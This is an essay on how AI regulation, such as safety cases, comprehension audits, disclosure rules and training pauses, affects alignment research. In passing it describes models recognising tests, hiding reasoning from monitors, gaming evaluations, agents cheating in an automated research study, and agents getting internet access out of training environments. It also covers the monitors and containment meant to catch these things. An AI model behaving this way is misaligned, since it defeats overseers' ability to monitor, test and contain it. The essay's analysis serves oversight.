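A research duty is attractive because it can fund work whose results nobody can yet specify, while regulators can use tests and safety cases only to get the kinds of evidence they know how to ask for. But a quota also needs a definition of alignment research. Training a model to follow instructions is alignment in the narrow sense, and it makes a better product, so a company could meet much of the quota by relabelling work it would have done anyway. A levy on developers to fund outside researchers would avoid the relabelling, though many of those researchers would then need access to the developers' models.

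### Safety cases before training runs

A safety case makes missing research easier to see because a reader can check which steps of its argument lack support. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries have historically used such arguments. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, OpenAI said that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and that the documents would ideally amount to full safety cases. OpenAI called these an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, since each new level of capability brings new complexity.

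OpenAI is applying the guidelines to itself. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese journalist 卜淑情, describes them most fully. After the training team writes its case, a member of another team looks for flaws in the argument, independently estimates the risk, and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the training run. Auditors get enough access to check the case, and the leaders in charge of a run answer for it in their performance reviews.

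Several of the guidelines would require alignment research. After a serious incident, researchers would look for the root cause with experiments such as ablations, in which they remove one ingredient of training and see what changes. OpenAI would then publish its conclusions. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should also track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds that block a run. This would require a reliable measure of test recognition, which researchers don't yet have.

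A developer can test the finished model if it writes its safety case after training, but if it writes the case before or during training, it must predict how the finished model will behave. To do that well, it would need to know how far results from small training runs apply to large ones, and how early in training a bad tendency can be detected. Both are open questions in alignment research, and developers can currently release a model without answering either.

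The guidelines have two weaknesses as a model for legislation. They cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment inside or outside the company, and everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, which loses money when a run stops. In November OpenAI confirmed that it had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements were slowing its releases. A company that accepts such delays alone has reason to relax its standard when a rival pulls ahead, whereas a law would delay its rivals too.

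An AI-assisted summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), reports that OpenAI has since proposed industry-wide thresholds at which developers would have to show adequate safeguards before going further. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. According to the summary, OpenAI left open both the exact threshold and what a developer must do to pass. Until these are settled, researchers can't tell whether the check would require new methods or just more documentation.

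### Comprehension audits

Comprehension audits, in which staff have to explain AI-assisted research without AI help, would give companies a reason to make sure their staff understand that research. Bodkin and colleagues compare the audit meeting to a thesis defense. The company gets too little notice for its staff to cram, and the auditors ask what the staff understood when they approved the work. Different colleagues can answer for different parts of the work, and they need to know its design, code and process in more depth than its results.

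If the staff fail, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until they close the gap. After repeated failures, the whole unit can lose its authority to release anything, and the company may have to withdraw earlier releases. Individuals face no discipline, because people who fear for their jobs would hide what they don't know.

Auditors could detect a widespread loss of understanding from a small sample. If staff would fail a quarter of randomly chosen audits, 17 audits would give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they would fail only 5%, a 99% chance would take 90 audits, so auditors would have to concentrate on work that already looked suspicious.

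Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of the problem in open-source AI projects run by 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Over the same period, human reviewers' comments per line of code fell by more than half, whether or not the researchers detected AI use. This suggests reviewers are paying less attention to each line, but it doesn't measure how much they understand, and companies' private projects may differ.

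The audits would both help and hinder alignment research. A person who understands an AI-run experiment is more likely to notice that the AI cut corners or faked a result, which matters especially if the experiment is meant to show that a model is safe. But the audits would limit alignment research, like any other research, to what people can follow. If AI systems could do sound alignment research much faster than people can read it, the rule would slow that research down. It would also reward anyone who found a way to make such research easier to check, which is one aim of scalable oversight. No developer has yet tried the audits, so their grading standards are untested.

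### Whether compliance takes researchers away from alignment

All these duties require staff, and the people who can explain a model's evaluations to a regulator are often the people who ran them. Compliance may therefore take time from alignment research, but there seems to be no public figure for the hours that alignment researchers at any frontier developer spend on legal compliance.

The closest figures concern safeguards that OpenAI adopted voluntarily. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the inference computing (used to run models rather than train them) that it covers. The monitoring applies to all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, including many alignment experiments. If a research team had to absorb the extra computing within a fixed budget, it could do about 17% fewer runs, since 1/1.2 is roughly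 0.83. OpenAI also said that stricter security had taken substantial engineering work and delayed frontier research. It prioritized moving safety and alignment work into the secured environments, which shows that a company can choose which research to delay most.

The monitors examine a model's internal activations at every token it produces and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. Alignment researchers could also learn a lot from the records about how often models misbehave in ordinary work.

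Documentation may take very little staff time. In May OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices meet legal requirements in California and the EU. It applies parts of OpenAI's existing Preparedness Framework, which remains the basis of the company's approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. If the new document mostly restates what staff were already doing, it took few of them away from research, but it also gave them little new to investigate. Laws that divert more staff also tend to require more research, so a critic who says that a law is both burdensome and empty needs to explain what work takes up the time.

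Comprehension audits would take roughly 102 hours of staff time a quarter, or about a fifth of one full-time job, assuming seventeen 90-minute meetings with four contributors each. Auditors would need far more time because they must also learn the company's systems and prepare for each meeting. They must be experts in the subject, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that few organisations can supply such people. The shortage may therefore be worse among auditors than among the researchers they audit.

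Some writers expect rules to save companies time. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites companies' reports that well-designed governance streamlines their development, as well as research on environmental rules that prompted innovation. But companies' reports about themselves are weak evidence in either direction, and nobody has shown that the environmental findings apply to alignment teams.

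### Working to the required test

A developer that must pass a particular test will study how to pass it. Some of this work is useful. For example, training a model to stop attacking off-limits targets in a simulation may also make it less likely to attack real ones. But the company's interest ends when the model passes, even if the improvement doesn't extend to anything else. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less informative once people aim at it.

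AI models can also learn to optimize for the measure used to judge them. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) examines a proposal to train AI agents to obey the law and warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent has learned to look lawful under evaluation. An agent trained on the letter of a rule may find the easiest way to satisfy the wording while defeating the purpose. Training it on the spirit of the rule avoids this, but the agent then has to judge what the rule is for, which requires much of the moral reasoning the rule was supposed to replace.

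Developers could meet OpenAI's proposed threshold for test recognition without making their models any less able to recognise tests. The simplest way to measure recognition is to count how often a model's written reasoning mentions being tested. A developer above the threshold could get below it by training the model not to mention tests, though the model might recognise them as well as before. Another of OpenAI's guidelines, according to The Indian Express, is that automated graders should not see a model's reasoning. This offers some protection, because those graders can't directly reward a model for leaving something out of its reasoning. A law that adopted the threshold without the restriction on graders could make test results less trustworthy while making them appear more so.

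Keeping the required test secret makes it harder to train for. An independent evaluator could hold back part of the test and replace it regularly, or choose what to examine at short notice, as the comprehension auditors would. But secrecy also keeps other researchers from checking whether the test measures what it is supposed to. As a compromise, the evaluator could publish each version after retiring it.

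### Small aircraft and the problem of fixed standards

A required method can also become obsolete while the law still requires it. American rules for certifying small aircraft had this problem for decades. Until August 2017, Part 23 of the federal aviation regulations, which sets safety standards for new small aeroplane designs, prescribed many details of design and testing. A manufacturer whose design the rules hadn't anticipated had to negotiate special conditions with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or persuade it that the design was just as safe.

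The old aviation rules on spins are a good example. In a spin, an aeroplane whose wings have lost lift descends in a tight corkscrew. The rules required an ordinary single-engine aeroplane either to resist spinning or to recover from a one-turn spin within one more turn. But a spin that begins close to the ground kills the occupants before any aeroplane could recover, so a design might pass the test and give no protection where people needed it most. In the 1990s the manufacturer Cirrus took a better approach with its SR20, which had a wing designed to keep the pilot in control near a stall and a parachute that could lower the whole aircraft. The FAA accepted the combination as equivalent to meeting the spin standard, but as an exception that Cirrus had to argue for.

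The FAA's 2017 reform replaced many prescriptive design rules with statements of the result a design must achieve. For example, an ordinary single-engine aeroplane must not tend to depart from controlled flight by accident, and the manufacturer can show this with industry standards that the FAA has accepted. Congress ordered the change in 2013 with a deadline of December 2015, which the FAA missed by more than a year. If a required alignment test took as long to replace, it would still be in force after several generations of frontier models had been released.

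It is hard to say how much safety innovation the old rules prevented. American production of small aircraft had collapsed in the 1980s, but manufacturers largely blamed lawsuits. Owners who built their own aircraft didn't have to meet Part 23 and could fit cheap modern instruments sooner, but their aircraft also had a disproportionate share of accidents. Exemption from fixed standards therefore didn't make flying safer by itself, and many of the old requirements were based on lessons from earlier crashes.

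Fixed standards would probably age worse in alignment than in aviation. The spin test may have measured the wrong thing, but it kept measuring spin recovery equally well because aeroplanes don't behave differently when they are being tested. An alignment test becomes less informative as models learn to recognise it. The EU's combination of general duties and a voluntary Code of Practice resembles the reformed Part 23, and officials can revise a code faster than a statute. But this approach gives companies more influence over the standards, which they help to write, and requires a regulator with enough expertise to judge unfamiliar methods.

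### Whether disclosure discourages the search for flaws

Disclosure duties also give companies a reason not to look for flaws, because a company can't disclose a flaw it hasn't found. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) shows when this reason matters.

In the model, each firm sells a product that causes some expected harm *h* to its users. The firm doesn't know *h* at first but can pay to find out, and the cost varies by firm. Customers know how harm varies across products, but not how harmful a particular product is or whether its maker has tested it. The more harm they expect, the fewer of them buy and the lower the firm's profit, π(*h*).

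When disclosure is mandatory, a firm that tests must publish whatever it finds. If it doesn't test, customers assume average harm. The value of testing to the firm is therefore

E[π(*h*)] − π(E[*h*]),

where E stands for the average over all possible levels of harm. When disclosure is voluntary, the firm publishes good results and hides bad ones. Customers grow suspicious of silence, but they can't be sure what it means, since a silent firm may simply not have tested. If π_s is the profit of a silent firm, the value of testing becomes

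E[max(π(*h*), π_s)] − π_s.

This second value is higher because a firm with a bad result can fall back on π_s, and because customers' suspicion hurts a firm that doesn't test. More firms will therefore pay for tests when they are allowed to hide the results.

A hypothetical product shows how large the gap can be. It costs nothing to make, customers value it at anything from $0 to $100 in equal numbers, and its expected harm to each user is equally likely to be $0 or $40. At the best price, profit per potential customer is (100 − *h*)²/400, where *h* is the harm customers expect in dollars. That profit is $25 if they expect no harm, $16 if they expect $20 and $9 if they expect $40. Under mandatory disclosure, a test is worth (25 + 9)/2 − 16, or $1. Under voluntary disclosure, if half of all firms test, customers expect about $26.67 of harm from a firm that discloses nothing, and that firm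 earns $13.44. A test is then worth half of (25 − 13.44), or about $5.78. A firm whose test costs between $1 and $5.78 per potential customer would therefore test under voluntary disclosure but not under mandatory disclosure.

Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure of product risks can be better for society. Mandatory disclosure is plainly better given what firms already know, but voluntary disclosure leads firms to learn more. The difference disappears under strict liability, where a firm pays for all the harm its product does, because customers who are always compensated have no reason to care about the risk. That result is of limited help with frontier AI, since a catastrophe could cost more than any company can pay and many of the victims wouldn't be customers.

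The model's firms test to persuade customers. It leaves out a developer's ability to repair the flaws it finds, which is also important to alignment. In the following illustration, which isn't Polinsky and Shavell's, a test costs 1 and finds a flaw with probability 0.2, and early repair is worth 10 to the developer. Disclosing a flaw also costs the developer something, through lawsuits, bad publicity or attention from regulators.

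| Rule | Cost of disclosing a flaw | Expected gain, before paying for the test | Does the developer test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to disclose | 0 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | Yes |
| Duty to disclose | 8 | 0.2 × (10 − 8) = 0.4 | No |
| Duty to disclose, with a safe harbour | 3 | 0.2 × (10 − 3) = 1.4 | Yes |

The developer tests as long as its loss from disclosure is less than 5. If it has no duty to disclose, it finds and repairs the flaw, but other developers learn nothing. Under a duty without protection, the developer doesn't test, so nobody finds the flaw and it stays in the model. A safe harbour, which here would protect the developer from some of the penalties for what it reports, leads it to test again and lets other developers benefit from the result.

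Without a safe harbour, a developer with a legal duty to test would look for the cheapest test that satisfied the law. In the second row, the developer would lose 0.6 on average by running the thorough test. If a superficial test cost 0.2 and found the flaw with probability only 0.02, the developer would lose 0.2 − 0.02 × (10 − 8), or 0.16, and would prefer it. With the safe harbour, the developer gains 0.4 from the thorough test and loses 0.06 from the superficial one, so it chooses the thorough test without being ordered to.

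Polinsky and Shavell agree that mandatory disclosure would do no damage if a government could perfectly control how firms test, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do this. American rules require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one, and don't cover the durability of brake cables. Mattress manufacturers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not for longer, and needn't test whether the smoke is toxic. Bicycles and mattresses are simple products with obvious ways to fail, and a regulator that tried to specify every test for an AI model would miss far more.

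California's law already contains a partial safe harbour. Developers don't have to report a model's deception as a critical safety incident if it occurs in a test designed to elicit it. They must still publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, so flaws they find may become public anyway.

There is no direct evidence that disclosure duties have made AI developers test less. OpenAI published a good deal of unflattering evidence about GPT-6 Astra and released the model regardless, which suggests that disclosure still does developers little harm. If disclosures came to have greater consequences, such as regulators blocking models because of what developers reported, developers would have a stronger reason to look less hard for flaws. Regulators could weaken that reason by penalizing developers for flaws they left unrepaired or should have found, and by treating a flaw that a developer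 found, reported and fixed as a success.

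## Whether limits on training help or hurt alignment research

A regulator could also respond to weak evidence by forbidding the next training run. No American state has this power. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, in a November 2026 essay, proposed legislation that would let regulators block the training or release of a frontier model if they found the risk unacceptable. He called a general halt "infeasible and undesirable" in the same essay, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. A halt could give alignment researchers time to catch up, or it could deprive them of the models they most need to study.

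### The case against a pause

In 2023 a group of people who all considered AI dangerous debated whether governments should ban the training of models more powerful than GPT-4, then the leading model. *Pause For Thought*, a summary of the debate, reports that they couldn't agree on what a pause was, whether it was possible or whether it would help.

Nora Belrose argued that a ban on training new models would damage alignment research. Researchers learn by watching a model misbehave, changing how they train it and checking whether the change worked. Under a ban they could do this only with older models, and she thought people were already fairly successful at making older models behave. Other participants replied that this success might be shallow, since a model could learn to say nice things to the people who control it while keeping different goals.

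Belrose also pointed to the years before researchers had capable language models. They had little to experiment on, so they theorised, and in her view much of the theory was wrong and led the field into dead ends. Daniel Filan objected that some of it was right and had anticipated the direction of later research. The comparison also makes a pause look a little worse than it would be, because researchers would still have every existing model.

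Belrose's other main worry was a sudden jump in capability when the pause ended. Chips would keep improving during the pause, and developers would then use several years of improvement at once. The size of the jump depends heavily on the length of the pause. If the computing power that a fixed budget buys doubles every two and a half years, it grows by 15% in six months and 74% in two years, and is 16 times as large after ten years. Companies might also make the jump larger by building more data centres while they waited. Researchers would then face several new problems together, without intermediate models on which to study them one at a time. A government could reduce this danger by raising a cap in steps, although she expected pressure from countries catching up to make a gradual exit difficult.

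### Pausing when models are most useful

Some people who favoured a pause accepted that researchers need good models, but thought the models of 2023 were good enough for researchers to learn a huge amount about alignment. They also thought nobody could rule out that a modestly larger model would be dangerous.

*Pause For Thought* describes a compromise called the "Surgical Pause". Developers would continue until just before AI became dangerous, when researchers would have the most useful models to study. They would then pause for as long as their lead over less careful rivals allowed, so a two-year lead would permit a pause of slightly less than two years. This would be difficult because nobody knows exactly when that moment will come or how long the lead is.

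Current leads would permit only a short pause. Mathur reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are often a few months apart and that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones. One company pausing alone could therefore keep its lead for a few months at most, and all the American companies pausing together could keep theirs for less than a year. Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He concludes that such a short-lived lead isn't worth sacrificing safety for, but the shrinking lead also leaves less time for a surgical pause.

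Whether a pause helps alignment research can depend on whether progress is measured on a fixed date or when the next generation of models arrives. Suppose researchers make 10 units of progress a year with the newest models and 8 with existing ones. After a one-year pause, they are 2 units behind where they would have been on that date. But the pause also delays the next generation by a year, so they have made 8 more units of progress by the time it arrives. Developers could eliminate the 2-unit loss by increasing research effort by a quarter, if results rose in proportion.

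### Which problems need newer models

Whether limits on training help or hurt alignment research depends largely on how many alignment problems researchers can study only in newer models. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the need for newer models varies greatly by problem.

Many familiar failures also occur in small models. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) examined ten of them, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), in open models with roughly 2 billion to 7 billion parameters. Training methods that reduced a failure in one of these models also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Even those models are far smaller than frontier models, but the result suggests that researchers would still have plenty of work to do on known problems during a pause.

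Other problems would have been hard to study earlier. For example, GPT-5.5 Thinking had so little control over its written reasoning that researchers without access to GPT-6 Astra would have had little reason to see such control as a serious threat to monitoring. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that new models from Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a routine test. The institute had never before seen such signs of autonomy and deception without specific prompting, according to the Chinese journalist 刘 (2026) in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*.

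| Problem | What existing models offer | What newer models may add |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, jailbreaks and other known failures | Many examples, even in small models | Checks that the fixes still work |
| Recognising tests | Internal signals in small open models; stronger recognition in frontier models | Evidence of whether models exploit it more often |
| Control over written reasoning | Almost none in GPT-5.5 Thinking; a great deal in Astra | Evidence of whether long, complex reasoning can also be hidden |
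| Failures during days of independent work | Only what current models can sustain | Longer tasks with more chances to fail |

These findings support Belrose's claim that newer models reveal new problems. If governments had stopped training at GPT-4, researchers couldn't have studied Astra's control over its reasoning, but nobody would have been exposed to it either. Missing a new problem does damage only if developers eventually build a model that has it and researchers are less prepared for it as a result.

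Chen and colleagues suggest that researchers could depend less on newer models by training a forecaster to predict the next generation's failures from what developers know about the current one. Its training examples would come from past generations. A pause would give researchers time to build the forecaster, but they could test its latest predictions only after somebody trained the next generation.

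This makes the surgical pause look more attractive. Researchers would want one soon after a model shows an unfamiliar problem, when they have a model to study and the problem is still unexplained. Astra fits, because its control over its reasoning is still unexplained. However, a pause would mostly help people inside OpenAI, who have the checkpoints.

### AI systems as alignment researchers

Researchers also use newer models to do alignment research. Chen and colleagues, two of whom have ties to Anthropic, had Claude Opus 4.8 propose the training methods in their study. Five copies of an AI agent worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then trained the small model for about half an hour on one processor and shared the score with the other agents.

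The score came from three to five benchmarks, which are standard tests with fixed scoring rules. For each benchmark, the evaluators calculated

(score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline),

which is the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score that the method closed. They combined the shares with a geometric mean, so a method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero. They also rejected methods that significantly harmed the model's performance on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. The leading method improved on the untrained model for all ten failures, even on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

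For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the training hardware, whereas the participants were paid $150 an hour. Giving new agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

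Chen and colleagues say this isn't a direct comparison. The people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods for each failure. Taking the best of these noisy scores also overstates the agents' performance. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score would be about 5 points too high on average. Researchers at frontier companies, who have more time and resources, might also have done better.

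In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the same audit. The result provides little evidence about whether a model could align a much stronger successor.

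The study gives some support to both sides of the pause debate. AI agents can speed up certain alignment work, and better models may speed it up further, which is a reason to keep training them. But the agents used in the study already existed, so they could continue this work during a pause. The main experiments all used Opus 4.8 as the researcher, so they don't show how much a stronger model would add. A stronger model might also be better at cheating. Monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. But Chen and colleagues note that these agents weren't trying hard to evade detection.

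The agents also depended on having a benchmark to improve, and no benchmark exists for a failure that has only just appeared. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment could progress more slowly than capability as the remaining failures become harder to measure. An agent can try dozens of ideas in a couple of days if each experiment takes half an hour of training. If each took three days, an agent running them one after another could complete only 14 in six weeks. Time would then limit progress more than a lack of ideas, which strengthens the case for slowing capability research.

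### Exemptions for safety research

A pause is much easier to defend if alignment research can continue during it. But Belrose expected governments to require approval for safety research, in case it also made models more capable.

Abiri rejects the claim that regulation must deprive researchers of the models they need. He argues that frontier models already deceive people and pursue the wrong goals, and that researchers with full access still struggle to correct them because they lack understanding. He also thinks that compulsory adversarial testing and staged release would give researchers more structured opportunities to learn. His first point holds for the many problems that current models have. But he goes too far when he says that no amount of tinkering can make up for the missing theory. The methods in Chen and colleagues' study came from a great deal of tinkering, and they reduced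 all ten failures, at least on the available tests.

Abiri's example of regulated research is the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. Biologists voluntarily suspended some experiments, met in California to assess the risks, and let the work resume under containment rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. These rules became the basis of official American guidelines in July 1976. Citing a 2008 recollection by Paul Berg, one of the organisers, Abiri says that decades of research followed without a documented public health incident.

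Asilomar shows that scientists can stop, agree on conditions and start again, but it is weaker evidence that they can do so safely with AI. The good record may partly reflect a danger that was smaller than people feared, and the biologists could rely on physical containment that an experiment wouldn't try to escape. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that when OpenAI set AI agents to look for weaknesses in its own training environments, the agents found ways to get limited internet access through almost every outside connection the company had kept.

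An exemption for small experiments would also need careful drafting. Half an hour on one processor, at 4 × 10^14 operations a second, is about 7 × 10^17 operations, and California's threshold for a frontier model is about 140 million times higher. But if a cap counted fine-tuning together with the original training run, as California's threshold does, it could prevent researchers from fine-tuning an existing frontier model for even half an hour, because the original run would already have exceeded the limit.

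Separating alignment research from building the next model is even harder. Sonnet 5's work on Opus 4.8 was an alignment experiment, but it also involved an AI system helping to train a more capable one, so a ban on recursive self-improvement could easily cover it. Legislators could exempt training meant to reduce specified failures, but every developer would then have a reason to describe its training that way.

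### Rivals, defection and a rule for resuming

A government also has to make rivals comply, and somebody has to decide when the pause ends. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, published in August 2026 after the Hugging Face attack, recounts a conversation with antra, a contributor to Anima Labs. The author favoured a pause before the conversation and was more doubtful afterwards.

According to antra, the rewards for breaking a pause would be enormous, even if it were broken secretly. A country usually has to reveal a powerful weapon to benefit from it, but it could use a powerful AI system without telling anyone. Research on better training methods doesn't need huge amounts of computing power, so a ban on large training runs might scatter that research among people nobody is watching. Antra guesses that rules on training new models could last at most three or four years before someone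 broke them.

This was an informal chat, as the author says, and antra gives no data for the estimate. Even if the estimate is right, it rules out only a long pause. A pause of the few months that current leads allow would end well before then, although secret work could begin sooner.

Antra also doubts politicians would ever end a pause, and thinks developers would foresee this. A company that expects the ban to become permanent has more reason to move its work elsewhere than to pay for alignment research that might never let it resume. Matthew Barnett raised a similar worry in the 2023 debate, citing the temporary moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests that became permanent. Politicians could set the end date in advance, but researchers might not have made enough progress by then. Politicians could instead let training resume once a developer shows specified evidence of alignment, which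 would give the company a reason to pay for the research. But this pause could also last indefinitely if nobody knows how to produce that evidence.

An AI system might have its own incentives during a pause. Antra fears that a system kept under tight restrictions might come to see people as adversaries, and that this would make later alignment harder. Researchers have little evidence about this, but the possibility is a reason to check whether containment affects a model's behaviour outside the experiment as well as inside it.

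### What the 2026 pauses produced

OpenAI and Anthropic have each tried a voluntary slowdown. In August 2026, OpenAI halted internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements, according to *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026). It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company moved resources towards safety. After another model reached the internet during training in September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, then resumed on October 1, according to *Rogue AI threat* (IANS).

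The clearest results of the pauses were in containment and monitoring. OpenAI resumed training without live internet access and patched the weaknesses its agents had found. It also built Control Room, a system that can stop a model anywhere in its research infrastructure within 35 seconds. Every agentic task must now have an approved safety case, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. These protections are useful, but OpenAI hasn't attributed any new alignment method to the pauses, and two weeks is a short time to develop one.

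Anthropic's delay was more clearly directed at alignment. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January. He said the delay was meant to better protect the model's weights and improve "the quality of its alignment" (Rojas, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, 2026), and that no particular incident had prompted it. The delay could last longer if the safeguards aren't ready, according to Qatar Day's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training to Strengthen Safety Measures* (2026).

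Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees, many of whom had been making models more capable, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Mathur reports that dozens had already moved. Six weeks of work by 100 people is about eleven and a half years of work for one person, although only some of it will go to alignment and newcomers need time to learn the subject. The company is improving its reinforcement learning environments and pretraining data. Before adopting a significant new algorithm, it now assesses whether the resulting model would remain safe and easy to monitor. That could help a developer reject a design that is hard to monitor before it becomes expensive to abandon.

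Anthropic has also introduced a 14-day wait before a new model can help build its successors, according to Gangwar's *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (2026). This gives staff time to examine the model before relying on its work. If the wait also covers alignment experiments like Sonnet 5's, it will hold up some of the research it is meant to protect, though two weeks is a short delay.

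It is too early to know what alignment research Anthropic's delay will produce, and even good results wouldn't show how much the delay contributed, because the company could have moved the same staff without postponing the model. A delay does make moving them easier, since the next run needs fewer people. Neither company has published a comparison of its alignment research with what it would have done otherwise.

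Outsiders can't easily verify the reasons for a voluntary pause. 刘 reports that some observers wondered whether a company might use safety as an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the August pause would affect more distant releases, while the company still expected to launch a new model soon. Companies can choose to pause when doing so does them little harm, so they would probably resist a compulsory pause more than the 2026 pauses suggest.

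They do show that a developer can interrupt frontier training for weeks, transfer people to safety work and then resume. A law could make rivals stop too, so a company that paused wouldn't fall behind. But Anthropic chose which engineers to move and what they should work on, and a legislature would struggle to make those choices. If a law only banned large training runs, companies could keep the same engineers on capability research to prepare for when the ban ended.

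## What regulation did to research in other fields

The first frontier AI laws took effect in 2025 and 2026, too recently for anyone to have measured what they do to alignment research in the long run. In genetics, energy and the study of dangerous germs, governments changed the rules years ago, and economists have since counted the papers and patents that followed. They usually find research that a rule affected and similar research that it did not, then compare how the two changed. Suppose the affected laboratories went from 10 papers a year to 15, while the unaffected ones went from 10 to 12. The estimated effect of the rule is

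(15 − 10) − (12 − 10) = 3 papers a year.

Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate. It is correct only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule, which nobody can observe.

### Access to research materials

Genetically engineered mice are a standard tool for studying human disease. The chemical company DuPont controlled the rights to some of the most useful kinds, and academics who wanted them had to accept its conditions. In the late 1990s the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, reached agreements that made access cheaper. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) linked engineered mice to particular scientific papers and compared later research on mice covered by the agreements with later research on other engineered mice.

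Murray and colleagues found that research on the covered mice increased significantly, mainly because people took it in more varied directions. More new researchers also entered the field. People did not create fewer mice, even though they now had less control over them. The increase in variety is the most interesting result for alignment, because nobody yet knows which alignment methods will work.

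The study's main weakness is that the NIH did not choose the mice at random. It had the most reason to negotiate over mice that many researchers wanted, and work on those might have grown faster anyway. Academics also create mice partly to publish, so a company that makes its money by selling access to an AI model might react differently to losing control of it.

The human genome offers a test in the opposite direction, because a private firm, Celera, temporarily restricted access to some genes. Celera was sequencing human genes at the same time as the public Human Genome Project. When Celera sequenced a gene first, it held intellectual property over the gene until the public project resequenced it, up to two years later. *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2013) compared these genes with genes that had always been public. Celera's genes had 20 to 30% less subsequent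 research and product development, and the effect persisted after the restriction ended. Perhaps researchers had already built tools and expertise around the open genes and saw little reason to switch.

Celera's genes were not randomly assigned either. If the public project reached the most promising genes first, Celera's would have attracted less research under any rules. Williams got similar results from several statistical approaches, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. She and Bhaven Sampat later studied patents on human genes and found that, on average, they had little effect on follow-on research. The two findings are compatible because Celera restricted its genes through its data-sharing terms rather than patents. Together they suggest that the conditions of access matter more than who owns the material.

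Frontier developers also control access mainly through contracts and technical limits, so both studies support laws that let outsiders experiment on models. They provide much less evidence about laws that only require reports, because researchers could not have run new experiments on a mouse using only a published description of it.

### The Porter hypothesis

Economists traditionally assumed that environmental rules make firms less productive by diverting money and labour from production to reducing pollution. According to *Laboratory Safety and Research Productivity* (Galasso, Luo and Zhu, 2023), Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde challenged this view in 1995, arguing that strict but well-designed rules can prompt innovation that offsets some, or even all, of firms' compliance costs. This argument is known as the Porter hypothesis. For alignment, it matters most whether a rule prompts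 the right kind of innovation. Whether the innovation also pays for itself mostly affects how hard companies will resist the rule.

The European Union's carbon market is a good test of how regulation affects research. Since 2005, the owners of many power plants and factories have needed a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, so they save money by inventing ways to emit less. Whether the system covers an installation depends partly on its capacity, so two similar companies can face different rules because one owns a slightly larger boiler. Calel and Dechezleprêtre used such differences in *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change* (2016) to estimate how the market affected patents.

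"Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change: Evidence from the European Carbon Market" found that the EU Emissions Trading System increased low-carbon patenting by regulated companies by as much as 10%, without reducing their patenting of other technologies. It found no effect on patenting by unregulated companies. Europe's total low-carbon patenting rose by nearly 1%, which implies that the regulated companies were producing only about a tenth of it. Alignment research is more concentrated. If regulated AI developers did half of it and a law increased their alignment work by the same 10%, the total would rise by 5%.

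This kind of comparison is least reliable for the largest polluters, because few unregulated companies resemble them. Patent counts also weight trivial improvements and breakthroughs equally. Still, the study is encouraging because it found that the rule produced additional research of the intended kind and did not merely displace other research.

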